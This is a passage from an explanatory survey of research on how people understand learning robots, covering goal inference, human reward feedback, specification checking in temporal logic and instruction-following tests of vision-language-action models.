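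The video is also close to watching the agent itself. In a game, a developer can let the agent play on from the current moment, which would be more accurate than a clip of a similar moment. Towers and colleagues did not compare the two. Past clips would be more useful for a robot that can't safely try out its next few actions for an observer.

Each person answered only four questions per explanation, so one mistake lowered their score for it by 25 percentage points. Even with the video, only 11 people got all four right. The averages are more reliable because each is based on 400 answers, but the figures for individual goals are based on only about 100 each.

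Participants had to pass comprehension questions, but nothing checked whether they were still paying attention later. Some wrote that the task or the explanations confused them. Participants who spent longer on the questions tended to be more accurate. The correlation was only 0.33, but it is unlikely to be chance with 100 people. If some participants rushed, careful readers might do better than the averages suggest, especially with the reward forecast. Careful reading would help less with the next-action description when several agents would take the same step.

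Participants also had the advantage of choosing from a list that contained the right answer. A developer investigating a strange agent has no such list, and the agent may have learned to do something nobody intended. The experiment treated the training reward as the agent's goal, but an agent can fail to learn what its reward was meant to teach.

The four agents sometimes played poorly, even judged by their own goals. If an agent whose goal is to eat dots runs into a ghost by mistake, it looks like one whose goal is to lose a life, so an observer who describes the behaviour accurately may still choose the wrong goal. Towers and colleagues suggest using stronger training methods and training the agents for longer. That would make the results easier to interpret, but developers often need explanations most while an agent is still making mistakes.

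## Watching a robot while it is still learning

The Ms. Pac-Man agents in the goal experiment had finished training, so anything people worked out about an agent stayed true. A robot that is still learning changes its policy while the observer watches, so a correct mental model of it may become wrong. The observer also has to interpret *exploration*, which means actions the robot takes to learn what they lead to rather than because it predicts a good result.

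Early in its training, the robot at the junction, with a discount factor of 0.9, might have found the reward of 1 on the left but not the reward of 5 on the right. It would then value a left turn at 1 and a right turn at 0. If it always took the action with the higher value, it would turn left forever, so its training program makes it act at random now and then, as the tank's training program did in the strategy game.

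Suppose that after each run, the robot moves its estimate for the turn it took halfway towards the discounted total it received. On one run, a random choice sends it right and it reaches the reward of 5, which is worth 4.05 from the junction. Its estimate for turning right rises from 0 to about 2.03. That is more than 1, so the robot will normally turn right from now on. An observer who had seen fifty left turns no longer has a good mental model of the robot.

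The first right turn looks like a mistake to this observer. If the robot had started to the right and then turned back, it would have looked indecisive. People infer a robot's goal from its motion by assuming that it moves efficiently, as they did with the arm and the bottles, but that assumption is wrong when the robot is exploring.

### When a teacher punishes an experiment

Misreading exploration does more harm when the observer is also the teacher. Suppose a person can press a button to add to or subtract from the robot's reward. They have watched the robot collect its reward on the left many times, so when it turns right, they think it has made a mistake and subtract 5. The total for the run is now 4.05 − 5 = −0.95, and the robot's estimate for turning right drops from 0 to about −0.48, so it keeps turning left.

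The teacher wanted to discourage dithering, but has taught the robot that the better route is a bad one. The punishment doesn't even reduce the dithering, because the program sets the share of random actions separately from the estimates. Sooner or later the robot will turn right again, and the teacher may decide it is stubborn and punish it harder.

Praise can also teach a robot the wrong behavior. If the teacher gives a reward of 1 each time the robot returns to the left-hand path, the robot can collect more reward by repeatedly straying and returning. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Mark Ho and colleagues in which people's feedback created such loops, called *positive reward cycles*. The teachers used rewards to communicate what they thought of an action, but a reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize its total reward.

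An early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that untrained people teaching a simulated robot used rewards to guide its next action as well as to judge its last one. But a standard learning program credits a reward to what the robot has just done, so a reward meant to encourage the next action can reinforce the previous one instead. People also gave more positive than negative feedback. They changed how they taught as they formed a mental model of the robot, so a mistake in that model can affect the robot's training.

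### Nine people thinking aloud

Researchers have mostly studied what teachers believe by looking at the feedback they give. But feedback also changes what the robot does next, so this method mixes teachers' beliefs with the effects of their feedback. Hilpert and colleagues instead asked people to imagine they were teaching, but gave them no way to intervene.

In the first study, nine people watched an agent learn FrozenLake, a small computer game in which a character crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Five were students who had come across reinforcement learning before. The agent used *tabular Q-learning*, which means that it kept a table with one Q-value for each move from each square and adjusted the numbers as it played. People said aloud what they thought was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it was doing what it did. Hilpert and colleagues sorted their statements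 into four themes:

- Goals (23 statements), such as "It is trying to avoid the ice".
- Knowledge (36 statements), such as the idea that the agent had found the second row to be a bad one.
- Decision making (50 statements), which ranged from trying out moves to following a system.
- Learning mechanisms (18 statements), such as "it is just mapping certain actions to certain states".

That last remark is close to the definition of a policy. A tabular agent looks up the numbers for its current square and, unless it is exploring, takes the move with the highest number. Other people credited the agent with much more thought than this. One said that it had ruled out the first two rows and was considering whether it could take the third.

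Another inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. In the standard game, falling into a hole ends the run without a reward, so avoiding holes helps an agent earn the reward anyway. Someone who believed in the safety goal would often predict the agent's moves correctly, but would be wrong if a risky short cut became worth taking.

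The researchers isolated 264 statements, but the counts for the four themes add up to only 127. Merging statements with the same meaning may explain some of the gap. Some of the statements outside the themes were about things like the agent's eyesight or feelings.

People who watched six short clips made about three times as many statements as people who watched two full-length videos. The pauses between clips may simply have given them more chances to talk, and the comparison doesn't show that their statements were more accurate.

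### A cleaning robot and a pushing arm

For the second study, Hilpert and colleagues recruited 35 people online, excluded one who answered inattentively, and analysed what the other 34 wrote about two simulated robots. One was a cleaning robot that had to pick up two patches of dirt and reach the exit without breaking any vases. This was the FrozenLake agent in a new setting, with an extra reward of 1 for each patch it picked up. The other was a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table to a patient. It learned with *deep deterministic policy gradient*, a method for continuous movements in which one neural network chooses the movement and another estimates how good it is. The arm's reward depended on distance, with 1,000 points for delivering the box.

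People saw an early, a middle and a late clip of each robot's training. After each clip they estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned, then described its goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning. They also rated how relevant each theme was.

People estimated the robots' progress well. Their estimates rose from clip to clip for both robots, and they judged the cleaning robot ahead early on and the arm ahead later, which matched the rewards the robots were earning. Progress was easy to judge from the clips because cleaned dirt and a delivered box are easy to see.

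Hilpert and colleagues sorted the other answers into 16 groups by topic and did not mark them right or wrong, but some can be checked against how the programs work. "Trial and error" was a fair description of both robots. But one person wrote that the cleaning robot "has learned what furniture is". Its table contains only the values of moves from particular positions, so if somebody moved a vase, the robot would probably keep hitting it until enough new experience had changed the numbers. Another person thought it had divided the room into four quadrants, and a third thought it was calculating a path to the dirt. Somebody also thought the arm wanted to place the box safely for the patient, which again was not part of the reward. People explicitly mentioned machine learning in only eight cases, although everyone had read an introduction to reinforcement learning.

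People revised their mental models as the policies changed. Early on, some wrote that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but hardly anyone wrote this by the last clip. This is encouraging, but they saw the three stages in order and answered questions after each one. Someone who sees a household robot once a month has no questions prompting them to reconsider what they think of it.

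The clips may also have led viewers to overestimate how fast robots learn. The researchers made them by running saved versions of each policy. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 attempts and they saved a version every 500, so a 94-second video covered about 20 versions. If the robot broke a vase in one run and avoided it in the next, a viewer might have thought it had learned from a single accident, when it had trained for another 500 attempts between the two runs.

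The researchers had replaced the game's elf with a cone-shaped robot and dropped the question about the brain, but people still gave humanlike answers, so the elf wasn't the only reason for them. The new questions may also have encouraged such answers, because they were directly about the robot's goals and knowledge. That also makes it unsurprising that the same four themes came up again. A few people rejected the premise, writing for example that the robot wasn't making decisions at all. One researcher did most of the sorting, and Hilpert and colleagues suggest checking in future whether independent coders agree.

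### A robot that reports what it has learned

An observer would have less to guess if the robot explained what had changed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this idea to teaching. In its user study, a real robot arm either asked for corrective demonstrations without comment, acted out what it had learned so far before asking, or named the feature of the task it was unsure about. When the robot acts out what it has learned, the teacher still has to work out which misunderstanding caused a clumsy movement.

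*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes an experiment in which a learning robot explained itself to a human teammate. People searched 45 potentially dangerous locations with a simulated robot, which entered each one first with a camera, a microphone and a detector for chemical and other weapons. The robot then recommended whether to put on protective gear. The gear always worked but took a little time to use. Anyone who met a threat without it died in the game and lost a lot of time.

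The robot learned by reinforcement learning and represented its current policy as a decision tree. Each participant worked with one of three versions:

- One gave only its verdict that a place was safe or dangerous.
- Another also explained the decision from the path through the tree, for instance by reporting traces of dangerous chemicals.
- The last explained the decision and also what it had learned, based on how the tree had changed since the previous update.

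People who received both explanations followed the robot's advice significantly more often than either of the other groups and made significantly more correct decisions. The difference in how often people followed the advice seemed to come from the advice *not* to wear the gear, which takes more trust to follow. Across all three groups, 159 people made an average of 29.4 correct decisions out of 45.

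The type of explanation had only a small effect on compliance. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), the same researchers reanalysed data from the 148 participants who had also filled in a questionnaire about trust. The type of explanation accounted for about 4% of the variation in how often people followed the robot's advice after the first location. By the published figures, this narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.052).

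### Following the robot and understanding it

The researchers had scripted the robot's sensor readings, so everyone received the same 45 recommendations, five of which were wrong. Someone who followed every recommendation without reading any of the explanations would have made 40 correct decisions, over ten more than the average participant.

More correct decisions are therefore weak evidence of better understanding, because an explanation that only made people follow more recommendations would also improve their decisions. A person who followed 70% of the recommendations, chosen at random, would expect to be right 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 5 = 29.5 times, almost exactly the average. Following 80% at random would raise this to 33.

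People who understood the robot would follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, which is what appropriate trust usually means. The test of this is how people responded to the robot's five mistakes. In two of them, the robot declared a dangerous place safe, so people who were more willing to go without gear would have been more likely to die there.

The messages about learning did contain information that could help. In one, the robot said that it had misjudged the Unemployment Office and updated its model, but that it would "give the same recommendation" if it got the same readings again. Many people would expect a robot that has just learned from a mistake not to repeat it. The message corrects that expectation, and a teammate who remembered the readings could overrule the robot next time. But the message might also have reassured people simply because the robot admitted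 its mistake, and the overall totals can't separate these two effects.

An earlier experiment by the group gave participants a clearer chance to show understanding. One version of its robot, which did not learn, had a broken camera and was right 80% of the time. Participants who always followed it could expect to do no better than that, but those who worked out that the camera was missing armed people could. With this robot, better explanations went with better decisions, though this may again be partly because people followed it more.

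People's own habits mattered more than the explanations. The learning robot made its first mistake at the sixth location. People who followed it at the seventh went on to follow it about 19 percentage points more often at the remaining 38 locations than people who didn't. The type of explanation alone accounted for about 4% of the variation in how often people followed the robot, and adding their choice at the seventh location raised that to about 22%. People who scored higher on the questionnaire about trusting others followed the robot slightly less.

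Ratings of the robot were no better a test of understanding. People rated its benevolence about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale for each extra correct decision they made, after controlling for the type of explanation and how often they had followed the robot. Gurney and colleagues suspect that people who felt good about their own results gave the robot some of the credit.

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, also relied on ratings. They asked 228 people how useful they found a robot's explanations. People preferred a chance of success, as in "an 89.7% probability of reaching the table", to the Q-value of 0.621 for the same action. One of the methods for producing these percentages calculates them from the Q-value:

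chance of success ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q-value / total reward for finishing the task) + 1

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. The figure for the table fits this formula exactly if the total reward is 1, so the two explanations contained the same information in different words.

Expressing Q-values as chances of success could mislead people watching a robot that is still learning. Before the robot at the junction has tried turning right, its Q-value for that turn is 0, so the formula gives a 0% chance of reaching the reward of 5. After one successful run, the formula gives 80%. Once the robot has finished learning, it gives 95%, even if turning right and carrying on has led to the reward every time. An observer who heard "0%" would reasonably conclude that the right-hand route couldn't lead to the reward, when the robot had never tried it.

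## Checking a written specification of a robot's plans

An observer would have less to guess if a robot's behaviour had to follow written rules. Researchers in *formal methods*, the use of mathematical logic to design and check systems, write such rules as a *specification*, a precise statement of what the robot must and must not do. A program can plan a robot's movements from a specification. Other programs learn specifications from examples of behaviour, and researchers often present these learned specifications as a readable alternative to a neural network.

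Every symbol in a specification has a fixed meaning, so someone who knows the symbols can translate the specification into ordinary language. Many researchers therefore assume that people can also understand how a robot that follows the specification will behave. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested that assumption with 62 people.

### "Always" and "eventually"

The experiment used *signal temporal logic*, which describes how measurable quantities, such as a robot's position, change over time. Its two main operators, "always" and "eventually", each apply to a set range of time steps. "Always, from step 0 to step 10" means a condition holds at every step in that range, while "eventually, from step 0 to step 20" means it holds at at least one.

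Suppose a robot playing capture the flag has to reach the flag within 20 steps and stay at least two squares away from opponents for the first 10:

eventually[0, 20] (at the flag) AND always[0, 10] (distance to nearest opponent ≥ 2)

This specification is invalid because it allows a plan that loses, so it doesn't guarantee a win. A plan that passes right next to an opponent at step 12 and reaches the flag at step 18 satisfies both conditions, but in the game the opponent would capture the robot at step 12. The specification still looks safe, especially to someone who pictures the robot going straight to the flag.

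Extending "always" to step 20 fixes that problem, but the rules may also require the robot to bring the flag home. An engineer might add "eventually, from step 0 to step 40, at home". If the robot starts at home, it meets that condition at step 0, before it has moved. The second "eventually" has to go inside the first, so that the robot must reach the flag and, from that moment on, eventually be at home. The "always" condition also has to cover the journey back.

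The logic can also measure the margin by which a plan meets a rule, as Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. If the robot's closest distance to an opponent in the first 10 steps is five squares, it meets the two-square rule with a margin of 3. The margin for an "always" rule is the smallest margin at any step, because one lapse breaks the rule, while the margin for an "eventually" rule is the largest, because one success is enough.

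### Judging 30 specifications

Most of Siu and colleagues' participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also recruited people from formal-methods research groups. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from 60. Each came with a map of the game. Any opponents on the map stayed where they were. There were three possible answers:

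- The specification is valid, so every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it, for instance because the flag is too far away to reach in time.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses.

People earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performer won an extra $25. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33% on average. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have gotten 50% right on average.

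Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as text, or as a decision tree, which machine-learning researchers often call inherently readable. The text version replaced the formula's symbols with English words and put each condition on its own line, indenting nested conditions. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats. Since the text version had no unfamiliar symbols, such symbols can't be the main reason for the low scores. People tended to prefer the text but disagreed about the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest.

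Decision trees and rules are easy to follow one case at a time. Siu and colleagues quote a formula that another group's program had learned from data. Under this formula, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, the speed v must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise, y must drop below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. Anyone with a record of one run could check that run against the rule. But to judge whether the rule keeps a vehicle safe, they would have to consider every run it permits, including what can happen before time 470.

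The length and nesting depth of the specifications made no significant difference either, although accuracy fell slightly as both increased. The longest specification had only 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues note that all but the simplest mobile robots would need longer ones.

### A bias towards approving

People were right significantly more often than wrong when a specification was valid, and the reverse was true when it allowed a loss. This contrast shows that they leaned towards approving specifications. Guessing evenly among the three answers could explain the errors on specifications that allowed a loss, but not the contrast, because it would make people wrong two-thirds of the time on both kinds.

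Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That method gives the right answer for every valid specification and the wrong one for the flag example. The habit is dangerous in a safety check, whose purpose is to find the exceptions. It could also go unnoticed, because if 95% of specifications are valid, a reviewer who approves all of them will be right 95% of the time without ever catching a fault.

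Familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with the score (rank correlation 0.28), and some people who knew the subject well still scored poorly. Only 13 participants counted as familiar, too few to estimate precisely how much expertise helps. The researchers point out that experts seldom check specifications by hand in their normal work.

As in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

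Before the experiment, Siu and colleagues searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic along with words such as "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed people could interpret the specifications. Three cited social science research to support the claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors. The search covered one database and a few keywords, so it may have missed some tests, but it shows that researchers routinely made the claim without evidence.

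### Mistakes by people who know the logic

People misunderstand temporal logic even in much simpler tasks than judging a whole specification. At a research talk on robot planning, two computer scientists noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to temporal logic that the speaker and the rest of the audience had missed. The mistake prompted *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which tested students on a logic course and researchers who had already used linear temporal logic. This logic is an older relative of signal temporal logic and has no numerical time limits. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) later gave similar questions to people at a specialist symposium and their colleagues.

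| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

The symposium questions also covered a variant of the logic for runs that end, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when reading them.

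People often left out "always" or assumed it was there. Without "always" in front of it, the rule "if a person is near, stop" applies only to the first moment of the run, so a robot could obey it and still drive into somebody a minute later. People also misread "until". In this logic, "the motor is on until the robot arrives" requires the robot to arrive eventually, but many people accepted runs in which it never did. Some also thought the motor had to switch off on arrival, which the formula doesn't require.

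Several researchers made a mistake when specifying that a light should be on at exactly one moment. They wrote that the light is eventually on and is always off from the next moment. That formula also accepts a light that flashes ten times before staying off, because it doesn't restrict what happens before the last flash. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

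People did best when they only had to decide whether one run satisfied a formula. The symposium respondents got 8% of those questions wrong. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 study's answers to such questions, they found hints of the bias towards approving. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every condition except one, in which the runs broke the formula.

### What a machine can check

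Researchers in formal methods can reasonably reply that people needn't do this checking at all. Tumova and colleagues recommend specifications because they are unambiguous, and because a program can use them to generate a plan and prove that the plan complies. Being read by people is only one use of a specification, and arguably not the main one. In the capture-the-flag game, a program could search for a plan that satisfies the specification but loses, and it would keep searching after finding a winning plan.

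The program can do this only because the rules for winning are precise. A follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment, also called *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes *verification*, which checks that a system meets its requirements, from *validation*, which checks that the requirements are what people want. A machine can verify that a robot stays two squares away from opponents for 10 steps, but it can't validate the choice of 10 unless someone has also written down what the rule is for. The experiment used winning the game as a stand-in for intentions that are harder to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists.

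An engineer who misunderstands "until" will get a robot that provably follows the wrong rule. Greenman and colleagues note that a checking tool may not expose the error, because the robot and the formula can be wrong in the same way. The proofs also depend on the program's model of the world, so a guarantee based on an outdated map of a building may fail if a corridor is blocked. These limits are not arguments against machine checking, but people still have to check that the specification says what they intend, which Siu and colleagues found they do badly.

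### Making people produce examples

Hurley and colleagues, from the same laboratory as the first study, tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid". The specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

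A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups first had to draw plans on the map. To answer "valid", they had to produce three plans that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they had to produce one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any plan that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct | Average time |
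|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although people who drew plans spent about twice as long on the task. With around 15 people in each group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is 15 points above chance. The margin in the first experiment was similar, at 12 points, so the higher score doesn't show that people understood the specifications better.

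The exercise may have failed because three winning plans don't rule out a losing one, and a single losing plan is enough to prove a specification invalid. On invalid specifications, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied the specification. They probably understood the rules well enough to find three winning plans and then stopped looking. Without feedback, 34% of the plans people drew broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

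The bias towards approving did not clearly reappear, since accuracy didn't differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. But in two groups, approving required three plans and rejecting required only one, which may have discouraged people from approving. Confidence again did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and check whether it could get itself caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than logicians. They also propose that a program show people plans that only just satisfy the specification. That would help in many cases, but the plans with the smallest margins aren't always the worst. In the flag example, a robot that runs into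 an opponent at step 18 may have kept well clear of everyone for the first 10 steps.

### Putting the rules into plain English

Translating a specification into English may not help people check it. The text format in the first experiment brought no significant gain, and in the 1990s Rick Vinter and colleagues found that people who read specifications in natural language relied on the shortcuts of everyday conversation instead of reasoning logically. Hurley and colleagues avoided full English sentences for that reason.

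Automatic translations can also be hard to read. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that writes its own practice questions. It translated one formula as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". This means that there is some moment at which, if n is true, z is true from then on. The researchers admit that the wording is confusing.

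Language models write more fluently. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses them to turn a written requirement into a formula and briefly explain how each part of the formula relates to the original wording. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) translates the formula back into English and uses a language model, rather than a person, to score whether the objects, spatial relations, timing and negations match those in the original instruction.

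Such a comparison can reveal that a formula has 100 steps where the instruction had 10, but it can't reveal a flaw in the instruction itself. For example, an instruction to stay away from opponents for the first 10 steps doesn't cover what the robot does after that. An accurate formula and an accurate translation will both have the same gap, so the comparison will show no mismatch.

### Choosing between examples

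Another approach is to let people judge examples, which they do fairly well, and leave the formulas to a program. Even specialists find examples useful. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), logicians writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations report that a tool that generates example behaviours for a formula helped them correct their own drafts.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called pick around this idea. A language model proposes several formulas for what the user has described, and the tool can add variants that contain common mistakes. The tool then takes two candidates and finds a run that one accepts and the other rejects. The user says whether they want that run, and the tool drops the candidates that disagree with the answer. In the flag example, one candidate might require the robot to avoid opponents for 10 steps and another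 for 20. The tool would show a run in which the robot meets an opponent at step 12. Anyone who wants to win would reject that run, so the tool would drop the 10-step candidate.

In the researchers' experiments, pick did significantly better than showing people the candidate formulas. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on linear temporal logic. The participants knew essentially nothing about the logic and only classified runs. The candidates were answers people had given in the earlier studies of misconceptions, so the wrong ones were mistakes people really make. Participants typically needed 8 classifications to deal with three candidates and 13 to deal with nine.

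The same method can work without a list from a language model. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts with two labelled runs. For example, in the correct run a robot picks up a parcel and then delivers it, and in the incorrect run it does both at the same instant. The program then searches up to millions of formulas and requests labels for runs on which the remaining formulas disagree.

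These methods cope better with people's bias towards approving than asking for a yes-or-no judgement of a whole specification, because the program finds the awkward case and shows it to the person. But the program picks runs that distinguish between the candidate specifications. If every candidate leaves out the journey home with the flag, the user will notice only if one of the runs happens to end at the flag and they remember that the robot was supposed to come back.

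## Robots that appear to follow instructions

Most people would rather tell a robot what to do in ordinary words than write or check a specification. *Vision-language-action models* make this possible. They are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", into robot movements. If the soup ends up in the basket, the robot may have understood the request, or it may have learned to put soup into baskets whenever it sees the two together. Anyone watching will probably conclude that it understood, because people read goals into motion and they already know this goal from typing the instruction.

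### From images and words to movements

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes how two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, work. Each has two parts. The first is a vision-language model, the kind of network that can answer questions about a photograph. It converts the images and the instruction into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and combines them over many layers. The second part, the *action expert*, uses those activations to produce a short burst of movement. The robot carries out the burst, takes new pictures and starts again. In DeepThinkVLA, a similar model, a burst has ten steps of seven numbers each: three for shifting the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper.

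The action experts in π0.5 and GR00T work much like the diffusion models that draw legible paths. In training, a program mixes a movement from a human demonstration with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × demonstrated movement

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the demonstrated movement minus the noise. If the person moved the hand 2 centimetres and the noise is 6, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 4 and the correct prediction is 2 − 6 = −4. Once trained, the network uses these predictions to turn pure noise into a movement.

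Training rewards the network for matching the demonstration, regardless of how it does so. Neither model has a separate component for linking words to objects.

### Doing the task without the instruction

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model normally and another with every instruction blanked out. They tested both on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. The normal model succeeded in 47.8% of trials, and the model that had never seen an instruction succeeded in 44.6%.

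The test scenes made this possible. People usually collect training data by repeating one task in one setting, so a picture of a cabinet nearly always comes with "open the cabinet". The test scenes looked much like the training scenes, so a model could work out the task from the picture. Bayes' rule shows how little the words then add:

P(movement | image, instruction) = P(movement | image) × P(instruction | image, movement) / P(instruction | image)

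If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the last two probabilities are both 1 and the instruction doesn't change how probable any movement is. If ten instructions are equally common in a scene, P(instruction | image) is 0.1. A movement that fits only the given instruction then becomes ten times as probable once the model takes the instruction into account.

The experiment doesn't show that the normal model ignored its instructions, because the other model had trained without any. It shows that these 24 tasks can't distinguish a robot that follows instructions from one that doesn't. To do that, a test needs one scene in which several tasks are possible. Lian and colleagues ran such a test with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

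| Task set | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten tasks in the Goal set share a scene, where the robot might have to put a bowl in a drawer or on the stove. Without instructions, the model scored about the same as if it had picked a task at random and done it well. The normal model scored 97.4%, which is good evidence that it used its instructions.

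A robot that follows ten instructions correctly could still have learned each sentence only as a label for one task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites tests in which success fell to about zero when the robot was told to do a task it hadn't trained on. A stricter test would therefore keep the scene the same and ask for a new task.

### Blank and negative instructions

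Grant and co-authors also tried the reverse of the LangForce experiment, giving blank instructions to models that had trained with real ones.

| Model | Object, real instruction | Object, blank | Goal, real instruction | Goal, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

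All four models depended more on the instruction when the scene alone didn't determine the task. The size of the effect varied, and a fifth model, SmolVLA, dropped from 89% to zero on the Object tasks. Failing on a blank instruction doesn't prove that a model understands real ones, since blank text may be unlike anything in its training data.

When the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it normally. Someone who only made positive requests would never discover this.

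### Copying activations from one task to another

Grant and colleagues tested what the activations represent by recording them while a robot did one task, then copying them into the action expert while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. If the activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the robot should look for a cup in the new scene. If they represented a path to a particular spot, it should go to that spot regardless of what was there.

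Over 1,968 simulated runs, π0.5's movements resembled the copied task rather than the requested one 99.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These percentages exclude moments when the movement was about equally close to both tasks. Excluding them matters little for π0.5 but a lot for some of the other models.

The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm. With activations copied from a block-stacking run, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. Copying in the other direction worked in 18 of 26 runs. Without copying, the arm never switched tasks. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs, sometimes closing its gripper on nothing.

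Grant and colleagues conclude that the model replays movements tied to fixed positions, which would help explain why such robots often fail when someone moves an object slightly. Copying activations is weaker evidence for this than the 50 out of 50 result suggests, because the researchers overwrote two of the action expert's 18 layers, both near the end, where the network may already have worked out most of the movement. Without copied activations, the same arm did go to the displaced object. The late layers therefore contain a path to a position, but the robot can normally use its cameras to choose that position.

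### Finding features and switching them off

Grant and colleagues also looked for *features*, patterns in the activations that go with something a person can name. They trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to represent the activations using only a few of its thousands of features at a time. They found features for 79 objects, motions and locations by checking which features were more active in tasks involving each one.

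A name given in this way is only a guess, so the researchers switched off individual features and ran the whole task again. Between 28% and 92% of concept-task combinations showed no effect, probably because several features contribute to the same behavior. But in π0.5 and GR00T, switching off one feature often stopped the robot from succeeding at all. That doesn't confirm the feature's name either, since removing something the network uses for every movement would have the same result.

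A description of the activations can also look accurate but leave out information the robot needs. One version of the autoencoder averaged the activations over all the steps in a burst of movement. It reproduced more than 95% of the variation in those averages, but when the researchers put its output into π0.5, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

### Blocking the image or the words

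Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, cut connections instead of copying activations. They blocked the action-generating part of a model from reading the image or the instruction, or stopped the image and the instruction from influencing each other earlier on. They then ran whole tasks, 200 times for each set. These are the success rates for π0.5:

| What the researchers blocked | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
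|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Words, while generating movement | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Image, while generating movement | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Earlier exchange between image and words | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Earlier exchange, and words while generating movement | 10.5% | 71.5% |

π0.5 does need the instruction for the Goal tasks, as the fourth row shows. It appears not to in the second row because the instruction had already altered the activations for the image, and the action expert could get the information from those. When the action expert couldn't get it that way, the robot was right about one time in ten, as if it were choosing among the ten tasks at random.

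The Long column shows that such experiments can be misleading. With the earlier exchange blocked, the robot always failed, but it succeeded 71.5% of the time when the researchers also removed the words. Lack of information can't explain the failure, because the robot did better with even less information. The words probably disrupted the action expert because they hadn't combined with the image.

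OpenVLA, an older model, behaved differently. It failed every task when it had no access to the words while generating movement, but without the image it still completed 44% of the Spatial tasks, compared with 75.5% normally. So a finding about how one model uses its instructions may not apply to another.

Shi and colleagues also edited the instructions. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" cut success from 75% to 30%, while other replacements made little difference. The robot often kept doing the task that went with the scene.

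### Single steps

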